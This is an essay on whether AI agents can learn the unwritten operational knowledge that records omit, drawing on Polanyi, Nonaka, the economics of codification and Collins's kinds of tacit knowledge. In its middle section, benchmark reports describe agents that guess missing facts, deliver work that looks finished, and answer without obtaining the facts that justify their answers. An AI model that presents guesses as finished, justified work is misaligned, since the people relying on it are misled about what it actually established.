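# Whether AI agents can acquire the operational know-how that records leave out

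## What working people know that the records lack

Operational knowledge is what a person must know to get a particular job done in a particular place, including exceptions to the procedure and the workarounds people use when it fails. Manuals, tickets and logs contain some of it. The people who do the work know the rest and pass it on mostly by talking to newcomers, showing them what to do and correcting them. Companies now give parts of such work to AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a language model, that take a series of actions with software tools to finish a task. It is still unclear how much of the unwritten knowledge an agent can acquire, and the answer depends on the kind of knowledge.

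In *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, the anthropologist Julian Orr (2000) retells a story that was popular among the photocopier technicians he studied. A machine suddenly began to make extremely light copies. The technician on the call could find no cause and, with nothing left to try, changed the toner (the dry ink that forms the image). This fixed the copies, but the technician was still unhappy because neither the fault nor the cure made sense. Then a user of the machine mentioned that he had recently refilled the toner bottle, although the rule is always to replace it. He showed the technician the toner he had poured in, which was for a different machine. All the electrostatic charges in that machine have the opposite polarity, so its toner could not have worked in this one.

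According to Orr, technicians reported their calls on forms, where they wrote mainly a list of numbers for the affected areas of the machine, a crude description of the problem and a list of the parts used. This call would be recorded as an area number, a phrase like "light copy" and one bottle of toner. Those entries would be accurate, but a colleague reading them might conclude that light copies call for new toner. That would waste a bottle on any machine that made light copies for another reason, and it would not stop the same user from refilling the bottle again. The form would leave out what the technician had learned, which is that users sometimes pour in the wrong supplies, so when a machine misbehaves for no visible reason it is worth asking what people have done to it. Orr heard this as a story in circulation and did not see it happen, so it does not show how often such things occur.

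### Knowledge, records and traces

Explicit knowledge is what someone has put into words, figures or diagrams, such as the rule about replacing the bottle. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not put into words, whether or not they could. A record is anything stored about work, such as a manual, ticket, form or log. Explicit knowledge may be missing from the records. For example, the lesson about refilled bottles became explicit as soon as technicians told it to each other, but the service forms still lacked it.

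A trace is a record that equipment or software makes automatically while people work, such as clicks, screen images, sensor readings or messages. Instrumented work is work done with equipment or software that records traces. A service call on a copier that logs page counts and fault codes is instrumented work to a modest degree. The log might show when someone opened the toner compartment, but it would not show which toner went in unless a designer had foreseen that someone might use the wrong one and fitted a sensor to detect it.

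A trace is therefore evidence of what a worker knew, and another person or a program may or may not be able to infer the knowledge from it. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that exchange knowledge on behalf of colleagues, calls what such systems capture "residues". These are the partly expressed traces of experience that surface while people work with an AI system, rather than everything those people tacitly know.

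### Unrecorded and unrecordable

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (2009; first published 1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He had in mind abilities such as riding a bicycle or recognising a face, which people use reliably without being able to explain how.

Writers on AI in business often quote that sentence to support two different claims, that nobody has recorded a piece of knowledge and that nobody could. *The knowledge your AI may never have* (2026), an article from the market research firm IDC, treats the two claims as one. It defines tacit knowledge as everything an organisation knows but has never written down. Its examples include a senior underwriter who senses a bad risk before she has looked at any data, and the common understanding of who really has to approve something, whatever the organisation chart shows. Anyone in the office could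 write down the real approver's name in a minute, but the underwriter may be unable to say what she is responding to. The lesson about the toner is like the approver's name, since it fits in a sentence and was missing from the forms only because they had no place for it.

The word "cannot" also needs care. In *Tacit Knowing*, an earlier article, Polanyi (1962) conceded that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. He thought this was consistent with his view because a cyclist could ride before anyone made the study. He also held that such studies are always incomplete, since a person who has learned each fragment of a skill must still discover the knack of coordinating them. To the objection that people do teach skills, he replied that the teaching succeeds only because an intelligent pupil discovers for himself what the teacher could not tell him.

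An expert's inability to explain a skill does not show that the skill cannot be recorded, because another observer or an instrument might still capture it. How much knowledge is beyond all recording has long been disputed, and Cowan, David and Foray (2000) contributed what they called "the skeptical economist's guide", *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. When a fact is missing from the records but the expert can state it, someone deploying an agent can ask for it and store the answer. If the expert cannot state it, a large set of the expert's past decisions might help instead.

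Various figures circulate for how much of a typical company's knowledge is tacit. KMWorld's *The third place of knowledge management*, a trade magazine column, repeats an estimate of 95% and accepts it as convincing, despite admitting to "no idea how this 95% figure was calculated." IDC's article considers 25%, 60% and 90%, concludes that there is no universal answer, and notes that Polanyi never estimated the share.

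None of these numbers comes from an agreed method of measurement, and it is hard to see what such a method would be. Calculating a percentage requires something to count, and nobody can say how many items of knowledge the toner story contains. Anyone counting unstated knowledge would first have to state it. The result would also depend heavily on whether they counted everything that has not been recorded or only what cannot be. A company therefore cannot use these figures to decide how much of a job an agent would be unable to do.

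### Where an agent holds what it knows

An agent can hold knowledge in its trained weights, in text supplied with the task, or in stored notes that it retrieves. It can also get knowledge indirectly, through tools that let it look something up or ask. A case from *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, by Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) at the business-process software maker SAP Signavio, makes the differences easier to see. An agent has to check suppliers' invoices against purchase orders, and one invoice does not match its order. The company's process diagram calls for clarification of any mismatch. A standard operating procedure accepts price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers. A procurement policy sends every deviation that involves medical equipment to compliance review, whatever the amount. At one subsidiary, the responsible specialist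 is determined by plant rather than by product category.

**Weights.** A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. They give the agent a general grasp of invoices, purchase orders and the reasons for comparing them, but not the €250 limit. Kirchdorfer and colleagues note that general-purpose models lack organisation-specific knowledge by default. A company can train a model further on its own material, but the weights then stay fixed until the model is trained again, while the company's rules keep changing.

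The model also reads any **text supplied with the task**, so someone can write the €250 rule there. The rule then takes effect at once, without training. But if a company runs thousands of agents, each with its own copy of the rule, someone has to find and correct every copy to lower the limit from €250 to €100.

**Stored notes.** The company can instead keep its rules in a store outside the model. A search program picks out the passages that seem relevant to the case and adds them to the text the model reads. If the search returns the €250 rule but misses the policy on medical equipment, the agent will approve an invoice that should have gone to compliance. To reduce such errors, Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose splitting documents into single rules and storing each with the conditions for applying it, the action it requires and the reason for it. When people repeatedly correct how an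 agent handles the same mismatch, the correction can also become a stored note, so the agent can gain from experience while its weights stay the same.

**Tools.** An agent can get knowledge it does not hold by calling a tool, which is a function that might read a database, search a mailbox or put a question to a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) formally models an agent that lacks a requirement and can either search existing records or send a question to a human, who serves many agents at once and is only intermittently available. While the question is pending, the agent can continue any work that does not depend on the answer.

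The copier example shows why the last of these matters. A current model very probably learned the principles of xerography in training, including the role of electrical charge. But an agent could not have learned in advance, from training or from its notes, that this user had refilled this bottle. He had to mention it or be asked.

### Guessing where a newcomer would ask

A new employee who meets a case that the procedure does not cover can ask a colleague. An agent may instead fill the gap with a plausible assumption and deliver work that looks finished. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for missing information, using 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, several necessary pieces of information are missing or obscured, and the agent has a tool for asking about them. When given all the information, four leading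 models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. The benchmark excludes tasks that an agent could pass by luck, so most of the drop reflects questions that the models failed to ask or asked badly.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) gave nine models office tasks with missing, contradictory or superfluous information. In 22.7% of the successful results on the easier tasks with such instructions, the agent had not obtained the facts that would justify its answer. In the mildest condition with missing information, OpenAI's Astra requested an average of 1.0 items per attempt, while the other eight models averaged between 0.2 and 0.6. The tendency to guess therefore varies between models, and nothing suggests that agents must guess. On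 the harder tasks, however, the eight models other than Astra averaged 0.0 requests in every condition.

Clarifying questions help an agent little if they don't address what the user left out. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026), simulated users described web tasks in their own words and often omitted requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had omitted. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question was not enough to recover the performance it had lost.

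Sometimes the exception is on record, but in a place where few would look. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional company, with contracts, support tickets and call transcripts, and asked agents what service credit a certain customer was owed. The contract record shows zero, but the correct answer is 15%. On a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen, and said the promise was not yet in the paperwork.

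Across eight questions of this sort, the best of twelve agents was right in 18 of 24 runs. Two of the questions required the agent to work out, from dates and other small clues, which of several similar records the company relied on. The twelve agents together got those two right in one of 72 runs. The four strongest agents searched less on these two questions than on any of the others, and never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing facts as the kind an employee learns in the first weeks. That is plausible, but they did not test the questions on people, and their agents had no colleague to ask.

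An employer who wants to know whether agents can acquire operational knowledge has three questions to answer. The first is what an agent can learn from records and traces, from asking people and from doing the job. The second is what it can't learn in any of these ways, because the knowledge is a physical skill, the customs behind it keep changing or the people who have it prefer not to share it. The third is how to tell whether an agent has learned the work, since it can get a correct result by guessing.

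## Whether unrecorded knowledge can be written down

An agent can learn from a manual or a log only if the relevant knowledge can be written down. Polanyi thought that some part of all knowledge necessarily stays unspoken. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka thought that companies can convert unspoken knowledge into documents and products. Some economists hold that much of it stays unwritten because writing it down would cost more than it saved.

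### Focal and subsidiary awareness

Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell rests on a distinction between two kinds of awareness. *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) explains the distinction with one of Polanyi's favourite examples. A carpenter driving in a nail watches the nail. She also feels the hammer against her palm, and she relies on that feeling to guide her strokes without attending to it. Polanyi called her awareness of the nail focal and her awareness of the hammer subsidiary.

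A person using a hammer cannot attend to it and rely on it at the same time. If she concentrates on the feeling in her palm, her strokes become clumsy, just as a pianist who thinks about her fingers loses track of the piece. Polanyi concluded that people can describe the things they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of the things they rely on. What counts as tacit therefore depends on the activity. Tsoukas points out that a driver relies on the gears without thinking about them, while a mechanic examines them.

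Polanyi found support in experiments on perception. The psychologists Lazarus and McLeary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they picked the wrong ones. They could not state what they had learned, but the experimenters could easily have written it down because they had chosen the syllables. Nobody chose the cues that an experienced underwriter responds to, so someone would have to discover them before writing them down.

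Faces are a harder case. Polanyi described how the British police had witnesses build a likeness by choosing eyes, lips and chins from slides of 550 facial features. He stressed that the picture could serve only as one clue among others. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, takes the same method as evidence that technology can sometimes help people make tacit knowledge explicit. The two readings are compatible. A witness who cannot describe a face may still manage to choose between pictures of noses, so what people can express depends partly on the means they have. The picture helps the police narrow their search, but they still need the witness to identify the suspect.

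Polanyi also made the much broader claim that even explicit statements depend on tacit understanding. Without it, he wrote, "all spoken words, all formulae, all maps and graphs, are strictly meaningless" (quoted in Bartholomaei). Tsoukas illustrates this with a map. A traveller has to find her position on it, trace a route to her destination and match the route to the streets and landmarks around her. Further instructions printed on the map might help, but she would have to relate those to the streets as well. In *Sense-Giving and Sense-Reading*, Polanyi (1967) applied the idea to conversation, where speakers rely on tacit knowing to give words meaning and listeners rely on it to understand them.

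This broader claim is about how people use records, and it does not imply that any particular fact is impossible to record. The rule about replacing the toner bottle is easy to write down, but Polanyi's point is that the written rule is useless to someone who does not know what toner is or what counts as replacing a bottle. Anyone writing down such a rule therefore has to consider who will read it.

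### Nonaka and the bread machine

Most writing on knowledge management follows a different reading of Polanyi, according to Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. It goes back to Nonaka, whose *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (1994) divides knowledge into an explicit kind, which people can transmit in formal language, and a tacit kind, which is personal and hard to formalise. A company creates knowledge by converting one kind into the other, or by passing it on within the same kind:

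- **Socialisation** (tacit to tacit): an apprentice learns by watching a master, imitating and practising.
- **Externalisation** (tacit to explicit): someone expresses what they know as a concept, a model or a metaphor.
- **Combination** (explicit to explicit): people merge separate bodies of explicit knowledge.
- **Internalisation** (explicit to tacit): people absorb explicit knowledge until they can use it without thinking about it.

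Gourlay, a critic of the theory, describes the sequence as a spiral in which each circuit builds on the one before.

Nonaka's best-known example is a bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita launched in 1987. He published the account with Hirotaka Takeuchi in 1995, and Tsoukas reprints it at length. An early prototype made poor bread, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, went to train with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, which was reputed to make the best bread in the city. Neither she nor the baker could explain his kneading technique systematically, so the company sent its engineers to the hotel to knead dough too. Tanaka eventually described the movement as a "twisting stretch", and told the engineers when the machine's propeller should move faster or more strongly. The engineers added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back while the propeller turned.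 After a year of trial and error, the machine reproduced the baker's stretch and the quality of his bread.

Nonaka and Takeuchi call this externalisation, because Tanaka turned a skill into words and the engineers turned the words into a product. Tsoukas objects that tacit knowledge cannot be captured or converted, and that people can only display it in what they do. In his view, Tanaka learned a way of making bread that no set of statements contains, so "twisting stretch" is not equivalent to it.

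The details of the case favour Tsoukas on this point. The phrase meant little to anyone who had never handled dough, which is why the engineers had to go to the hotel. Yet the machine made good bread, and its owners did not need to know how to knead. The team never stated the baker's skill, but kept changing the design and judging the bread until they found a mechanism that worked. The final specification was new explicit knowledge about ribs and propellers, which the baker had never had. The machine is enough for a customer who wants a loaf, but someone who wanted to know how the baker would deal with an unusual flour would still have to ask him. The theory's own proponents also chose a successful example, so it does not show how often such attempts work.

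Nonaka later softened the division between tacit and explicit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, which he wrote with Georg von Krogh in 2009, places the two along a continuum. Kimble thinks this still differs fundamentally from Polanyi's view, in which every act of knowing involves both.

### The economists' decision tree

Cowan, David and Foray started instead with codification, which means putting knowledge into a stored form that others can use without its author, and asked where it could happen. Much depends on whether there is a codebook, the shared vocabulary and rules that a reader needs to understand a codified message. In Kimble's account, their classification tree first divides knowledge into articulated, unarticulated and inarticulable.

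Knowledge is **articulated** if someone has recorded it in a codebook that the group refers to. The €250 limit in the invoice example is articulated because it is in an operating procedure that people follow. Such knowledge is already codified, so an economist studying whether to codify it has no decision left to analyze.

**Inarticulable** knowledge is knowledge that nobody could put into words. Cowan and colleagues set it aside as "not very interesting". Bartholomaei explains that economists have little to say about it because nobody can choose whether to codify it. A theory of such choices can reasonably leave it out, but an employer cannot ignore it, because an agent doing a job that depends on inarticulable knowledge will need that knowledge or some substitute for it.

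Most of the argument is about the **unarticulated** branch, where people could state what they know but no codebook is visible. Sometimes a codebook exists but the group has stopped consulting it. Cowan and colleagues give the example of scientists in a highly codified field who know the codebook so well that they mention it only when a dispute arises or someone's memory fails. Bartholomaei calls this a displaced codebook. A visitor who sees the scientists working without a manual may conclude that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues believe many studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake.

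In other cases no codebook exists. If everyone agrees about what they are doing and why, nothing prompts them to write it down. Cowan and colleagues think this is common in large organisations. If people disagree and an authority can arbitrate, it may issue a codebook to settle the dispute. Without such an authority, people often end up following a persuasive individual, whom Cowan and colleagues compare to a guru.

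The subsidiary where each plant has its own invoice specialist could easily be a case of silent agreement. The staff all know the arrangement and would have no reason to record it until a newcomer sent invoices to the wrong person. An agent that repeatedly made the same mistake would give them a stronger reason to write it down.

The idea of a displaced codebook is plausible for scientists who trained on the same textbooks, but it is hard to test. If members of a group can consult their codebook too rarely for an observer to notice, almost any fluent group might have one, and anyone could use the theory to dismiss any report of tacit knowledge. Convincing evidence would require finding the codebook itself. Cowan and colleagues called for detailed case studies to look for such codebooks. Bartholomaei proposed that researchers join the groups they study, and found in 2005 that applied work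 of this kind was still scarce.

Experts may also know things that the books they studied don't contain. Tsoukas recounts Polanyi's description of a medical student learning to read chest X-rays, who at first sees only the heart, the ribs and some spidery blotches while the experts discuss things he cannot make out. With persistence he begins to see scars and signs of disease. The textbook was available to him from the start, so he must have been missing something else as well.

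### When writing it down pays

Cowan and colleagues say that the choice between codifying knowledge and leaving it uncodified depends on the perceived costs and benefits. On this view, much of what other writers call tacit is knowledge that people could write down but have had no good reason to. A simple formula expresses the test. Codify when

*N × s > W + C + U*

where *N* is the expected number of uses over some period, *s* is the saving per use, and *W*, *C* and *U* are the costs of writing, checking and updating over the same period.

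According to Kimble, writing down new knowledge costs a group much less if it already has well-defined terms. Where no codebook exists, people must first develop concepts and a language to describe what they do, which is especially expensive if they disagree. In both cases, the cost continues after the first version, because each addition has to fit with the existing contents and may bring in new terms.

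Suppose only one experienced clerk at the subsidiary knows which specialist handles each plant. Other people who process invoices need to know this 40 times a year and spend 12 minutes finding out each time, so a written list would save them 480 minutes a year. The figures in the table are illustrative. In the first column, someone interviews the clerk and writes the list by hand. In the second, a program drafts it from a log that automatically records who dealt with each invoice.

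| Minutes over one year (illustrative) | Written by hand | Drafted from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 180 | 15 |
| Checking | 120 | 120 |
| Updating | 240 | 240 |
| Total cost | 540 | 375 |
| Saving (40 uses × 12 minutes) | 480 | 480 |
| Net gain | −60 | 105 |

A list written by hand takes an hour more work than it saves, so the clerk's knowledge goes unrecorded. Automatic recording makes the list worthwhile by reducing the time needed to write it. The list now saves as much time as it takes at 32 uses a year, down from 45. Even if drafting took no time, the company would need 30 uses a year to make up for the time spent checking and updating the list.

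Checking may also become harder, because the log shows who handled an invoice, which is not always who should have. If a specialist was on holiday for a month, a colleague's name will appear against her plant. The clerk whose time the company hoped to save will probably be the one who has to notice this. If checking took 240 minutes instead of 120, the total time would rise to 495 minutes and the list would again not be worth having.

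Research on recording technology supports both halves of this result. According to Bartholomaei, *The economics of knowledge reproduction by inscription* (Foray and Steinmueller, 2003) argued that new technologies were creating opportunities for people to reproduce what they know outside themselves, and that the lack of a script for a skill does not show that a script is impossible. *Tacitness, codification of technological knowledge and the organisation of industry* (Balconi, 2002) examined two decades of rapid codification, with case studies from the steel, semiconductor and mechanical industries. Tacit knowledge remained crucial there, but it now complemented codified knowledge, and people used it to solve problems and interpret data.

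Rare exceptions are the least likely to pass the test. With the same figures, a rule that people need ten times a year saves 120 minutes, far less than the time it takes to keep the rule correct. It would be worth recording only if each use saved much more, for example by preventing an expensive mistake. The policy on medical equipment might pass for that reason, even if such invoices hardly ever arrived.

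Replacing people with agents changes how often a written record is used. A clerk who asks once which specialist handles a plant will usually remember, so a written list mainly helps newcomers. An agent with fixed weights that keeps no notes between tasks needs the answer every time. Companies may therefore find it worthwhile to write down many things for agents that they had no reason to write down for staff.

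The formula is a better guide to single facts than to everything a company knows. Nobody can estimate *N* for an unforeseen exception, or *s* for knowledge that nobody has yet managed to state. The formula also omits a drawback that Kimble mentions, that competitors can copy knowledge more easily once a company has written it down. Kimble also cites an argument by Cohendet and Steinmueller that the benefit of writing knowledge down depends on how stable the subject is. A codebook for a physical process should become more useful as people add to it, but one that describes constantly changing social arrangements is less likely to.

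### Codebooks that need codebooks

Kimble summarises a logical objection that Paul Duguid, a critic of the economists' approach, raised in 2005. A message is useful only to someone who knows how to interpret it. The writer can add a codebook, meaning instructions for interpreting the message, but the reader has to interpret the codebook too. Either the codebook explains itself, which is circular, or it needs a second codebook, which needs a third, and so on.

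This shows that no text can supply everything its reader needs, which is close to what Polanyi said about maps. It refutes the claim that a company could transfer all its knowledge to a reader who knew nothing, but Cowan and colleagues do not make that claim. According to Kimble, they accept that some of the codes may rest on knowledge that is itself tacit, and that not everybody will be able to interpret them. In practice the regress stops at a reader who already understands enough. An accounts clerk needs no explanation of a list matching plants to specialists, and a small child's inability to understand it is no reason not to write it. The objection does, however, expose a hidden assumption in the cost test about who the reader is, which affects both the saving per use and the amount of explanation someone has to write.

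Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, complain that the tree ignores the difference between know-what (knowledge about the world) and know-how (skills and competence). Tsoukas quotes the rule for keeping a bicycle upright from Polanyi's example of the cyclist: for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A cyclist travelling half as fast therefore has to turn four times as sharply. The rule counts as codified on the economists' tree because somebody has articulated it, but learning it does not enable anyone to ride.

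Tsoukas argues that a rule cannot guide a rider until she has absorbed it so thoroughly that she no longer thinks about it, and that balance also depends on many particulars the rule leaves out. The first point concerns human attention, so it would not apply to a steering program that could recalculate the turn many times a second, but the second would. Johnson and colleagues are therefore right that a correct statement about a skill is not the same as the skill, but how much the statement helps in acquiring the skill depends on who or what is using it.

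Johnson and colleagues also argue that most relevant knowledge is mixed, which makes it hard to fit into a tree with separate branches. A defender of the tree could divide a job into parts and classify each one. This works quite well for invoices, since the routing list is separate from the judgement that a price looks wrong, but it works badly for kneading, where the skill lies largely in combining the movements.

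Their remaining objection is that codification is not always progress. Cowan and colleagues had partly conceded this by warning, as Kimble reports, that too much codification can lock an organisation into obsolete ways of thinking. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the whole exercise has limited practical implications for innovation policy and knowledge management. That seems a fair criticism of the tree as a general theory of what companies know, but too harsh on the cost test, which can settle whether a particular list is worth keeping.

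Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007) wrote in *The "codification debate" revisited* that the debate seemed to have reached an impasse. They argued that tacit knowledge comes in different types, and that judging how codifiable it is requires taking these differences into account. The sociologist Harry Collins similarly distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge.

The examples so far support them. The real approver's name is quick to write down, but a study of the underwriter's past decisions might fail. A team of engineers spent a year building a machine that reproduced the effect of the baker's kneading. The cost test uses one variable, *W*, for all three. It is useful for the approver's name, but for the other two the difficulty is finding out whether *W* is finite, which only an attempt can show.

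### The codebook a language model brings

Kimble concludes from the economists' tree that the same knowledge may be codified for one person, tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third. Whether a record contains enough for an agent therefore depends on what information the agent's language model already contains.

A model trained on a very large amount of text has a large general codebook. It can interpret the vocabulary of accounting, xerography and medicine, and technical shorthand that most people could not follow. Scientists may have stopped consulting their textbooks, but the model has probably trained on those textbooks or similar ones, so some of what an observer would take for the scientists' tacit knowledge may be available to it without anyone writing it down again. The model also needs less explanation than a human beginner, so notes for it can be shorter and take less work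 to write. These are inferences from how models learn. The economists were writing about people and did not test them.

The model lacks the local codebook. For example, a note might read, "Gasket invoices go to Marta's old desk unless it's a Bay 4 job." The three people who use the note understand it perfectly. The model's general knowledge covers gaskets and invoices, but not who sits at Marta's old desk or that Bay 4 is the name of a customer's project rather than a place.

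The cost test helps explain this difference. Authors write accounting textbooks because many thousands of people will use them and the contents change slowly. Very few people need to know about Marta's desk, and the arrangement may last only until the next reorganisation. Local knowledge thus has a small *N* and a large *U*, which is why so little of it reaches the records, let alone a model's training data. Kimble adds that communities often develop a private language, which is convenient for members and excludes outsiders. Anyone maintaining a codebook for it would have to keep revising it as the language changed.

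Ordinary words with a local meaning are more likely to mislead an agent than unfamiliar ones. An agent can recognise that it does not know what Bay 4 is and ask, although agents often fail to ask for information they need. But if "urgent" in one office means that a particular director has telephoned, an agent will probably read it in the usual sense and have no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. New employees make the same mistake until a colleague corrects them.

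Some writers would deny that a machine can have a codebook in the relevant sense. Kimble answers Duguid's regress by saying that people can learn to assign meaning to events without pre-programmed instructions. Bartholomaei cites Checkland and Holwell, who wrote in 1998 that attributing meaning is an inherently human act that no machine can perform. This was a natural view when computers mostly followed rules programmers had written. But language models learn how people use words from a vast number of examples, and they interpret a new note without consulting further written rules. In that practical respect, the regress stops with them as it does with people.

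Polanyi's own account of how people form concepts is closer to this than one might expect. He thought we recognise a normal room through the combined influence of thousands of rooms we have seen, most of which we could not identify, and that attempts to replace such recognition with strict rules had failed. He would still have insisted that understanding requires a person. Without settling that question, an employer can check whether the agent applies a note correctly to cases the note does not mention.

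Experts are often poor judges of what to write in a local codebook because they have used its terms for so long that they no longer notice them. An expert drafting instructions for an agent tends to explain the invoice rules but forget to explain what "urgent" means. Testing the instructions on real cases will probably reveal the omission sooner than having the same expert carefully reread them.

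## Three kinds of tacit knowledge and what each implies for machines

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from putting it into words. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people deal with one another, for example when they keep secrets or do not realise that a colleague lacks some fact. Somatic tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how human bodies and brains work. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society.

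A learner can hardly tell the three kinds apart, because she picks up a trade secret, a knack or a custom in the same way, by watching someone, trying it herself and being corrected. Collins thinks this is why earlier writers treated them as one. He separates them because they have different consequences for machines. He argues that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, or build machines that do without it, but that nobody can foresee how to do the same for collective knowledge.

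### Things nobody has said

Collins gives the example of an old warehouseman who knows where everything is. He could not list the contents of the store, but if someone shows him a broken part, he walks to the shelf that holds a new one. His company could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue detailed enough for a stranger to match a part to an entry. If he is reliable, keeping him may be cheaper. The knowledge is somatic in the man, but Collins counts it as relational for the company, which has chosen not to pay for a catalogue.

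Some people also leave things unsaid because they want to hide what they know. Collins quotes an account of Japanese potteries where a master answers a question by asking why the apprentice has not been watching, and where people describe learning the craft as "stealing the master's secrets". Other people want to tell everything but guess wrong about what the listener already knows, which Collins calls mismatched saliences. Sometimes neither person realises that a detail matters, because the expert hit on the right method by luck and never had a reason to change it.

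Collins concludes that people could make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once, because there will always be secrets, wrong guesses about what others need to be told, and things nobody has discovered yet. Nothing about this kind of knowledge prevents a machine from using it. An agent can use a list of which specialist handles each plant as well as a clerk can, once somebody has written it down, which is the difficult part. Mismatched saliences are probably a bigger problem with an agent than with a new colleague, because few people have a good sense of what the agent already knows.

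### Copying a laser

Collins first met these problems among physicists. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how laboratories learned to build the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in early 1970, two years after first operating it. It was neither large nor very expensive, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to recognise, because the beam of a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

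In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built a laser.

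Many laboratories failed even after a first visit and had to go back or telephone again, partly because the people they were learning from did not fully understand the device. One builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the machining impossible, but a second British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

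The published articles mainly reported what had been achieved and by whom. This was partly deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Another scientist said he told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The study therefore shows that these articles were not enough, but not that no article could be. In 1974 Collins declined to rule out success from print. In the Physics Today interview he remembered "very good information in the journals", but his original paper describes the early articles as claims to priority and little else. A later article did give scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances.

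One detail of the laser shows how such knowledge can become explicit. The leads from the capacitors to the top electrode had to be short. Bob Harrison, a physicist whom Collins watched at work, knew this and made them short as he understood the word, but his laser failed. A capacitor is heavy, so a builder working from a circuit diagram naturally stands it on the bench, which leaves the lead too long. Harrison eventually mounted his capacitors upside down in a steel frame above the bench. Physicists later recognised that the inductance of the leads was what mattered, and they could then replace the local meaning of "short" with a stated limit of eight inches.

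### Skills of the body

Collins invites skilled typists to write out the keyboard layout without looking at it. He could not do it himself, even though he was typing the passage accurately. Typing from clear print is a somatic skill, and machines do it easily. Balancing on a bicycle is a similar skill. Polanyi stated the rule for it, but a rider would fall off before she finished the calculation. Collins imagines her cycling on a small asteroid, where gravity is so weak that the bicycle would topple slowly enough for her to look up each correction in a booklet. On Earth her brain is too slow to follow the rule this way, but a steering program could be fast enough.

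Other somatic skills depend on what bodies are made of. Collins compares them to a sieve, which appears to sort stones by size. Using a sieve is much easier than calculating which stones will fall through, which would require accounting for their shapes, the friction between them, and how hard and how long someone shakes the sieve. Similarly, engineers may find it extremely hard to reproduce in other materials what tendons or neurons do, but Collins thinks it is possible in principle.

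Collins therefore expects machines to take over many somatic skills by methods that people could not use. Chess is his main example. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no program would beat a grandmaster, because nobody could write down how a master sees promising and threatening areas of the board. Collins agrees with Dreyfus that nobody had captured this way of seeing, but IBM's Deep Blue won without it, by calculating more moves ahead than any human can.

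An employer usually cares about the result too. If the cues the underwriter responds to are in the application files, a program might find them, or others that work equally well. But the files will not help if she is responding to an applicant's manner on the telephone.

### Customs of a society

A person cycling to work has to balance, but also has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the right way to do that differs between Amsterdam, Delhi and New York. A typist working from a damaged manuscript has to decide whether an odd spelling is a mistake, whether to correct it and how long to spend on it. These decisions depend on who wants the text and why. Collins's book contains two paragraphs of deliberately scrambled words, which he was confident his copy editor would leave alone.

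He describes the difference with two terms he developed with the philosopher Martin Kusch. A **mimeomorphic** action is one that people do, or could do, with the same behaviour each time, such as pressing a button to start a program. Someone who copies the movements has reproduced the action. With a **polimorphic** action, the right behaviour changes with the social context, so someone who copies an earlier performance will often do the wrong thing. Keeping a polite distance from strangers is polimorphic because the right distance depends on the country, the hour and how crowded the pavement is.

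One might hope to write a rule for every context. Collins tests this with a version of the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese, without understanding a word, by matching symbols in a table. Suppose that each question and each answer has 100 characters, and that a keyboard offers about 100 characters to choose from. The number of possible pairs is

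*100²⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰*

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Collins sets this difficulty aside and imagines that somebody has picked out all the sensible pairs. The table would still go wrong, because a sensible answer depends on what is happening outside the room, and because the language itself changes. At best it would hold the language of "a frozen moment". Somebody who lived in the society could keep revising it, but then the social understanding would be the reviser's.

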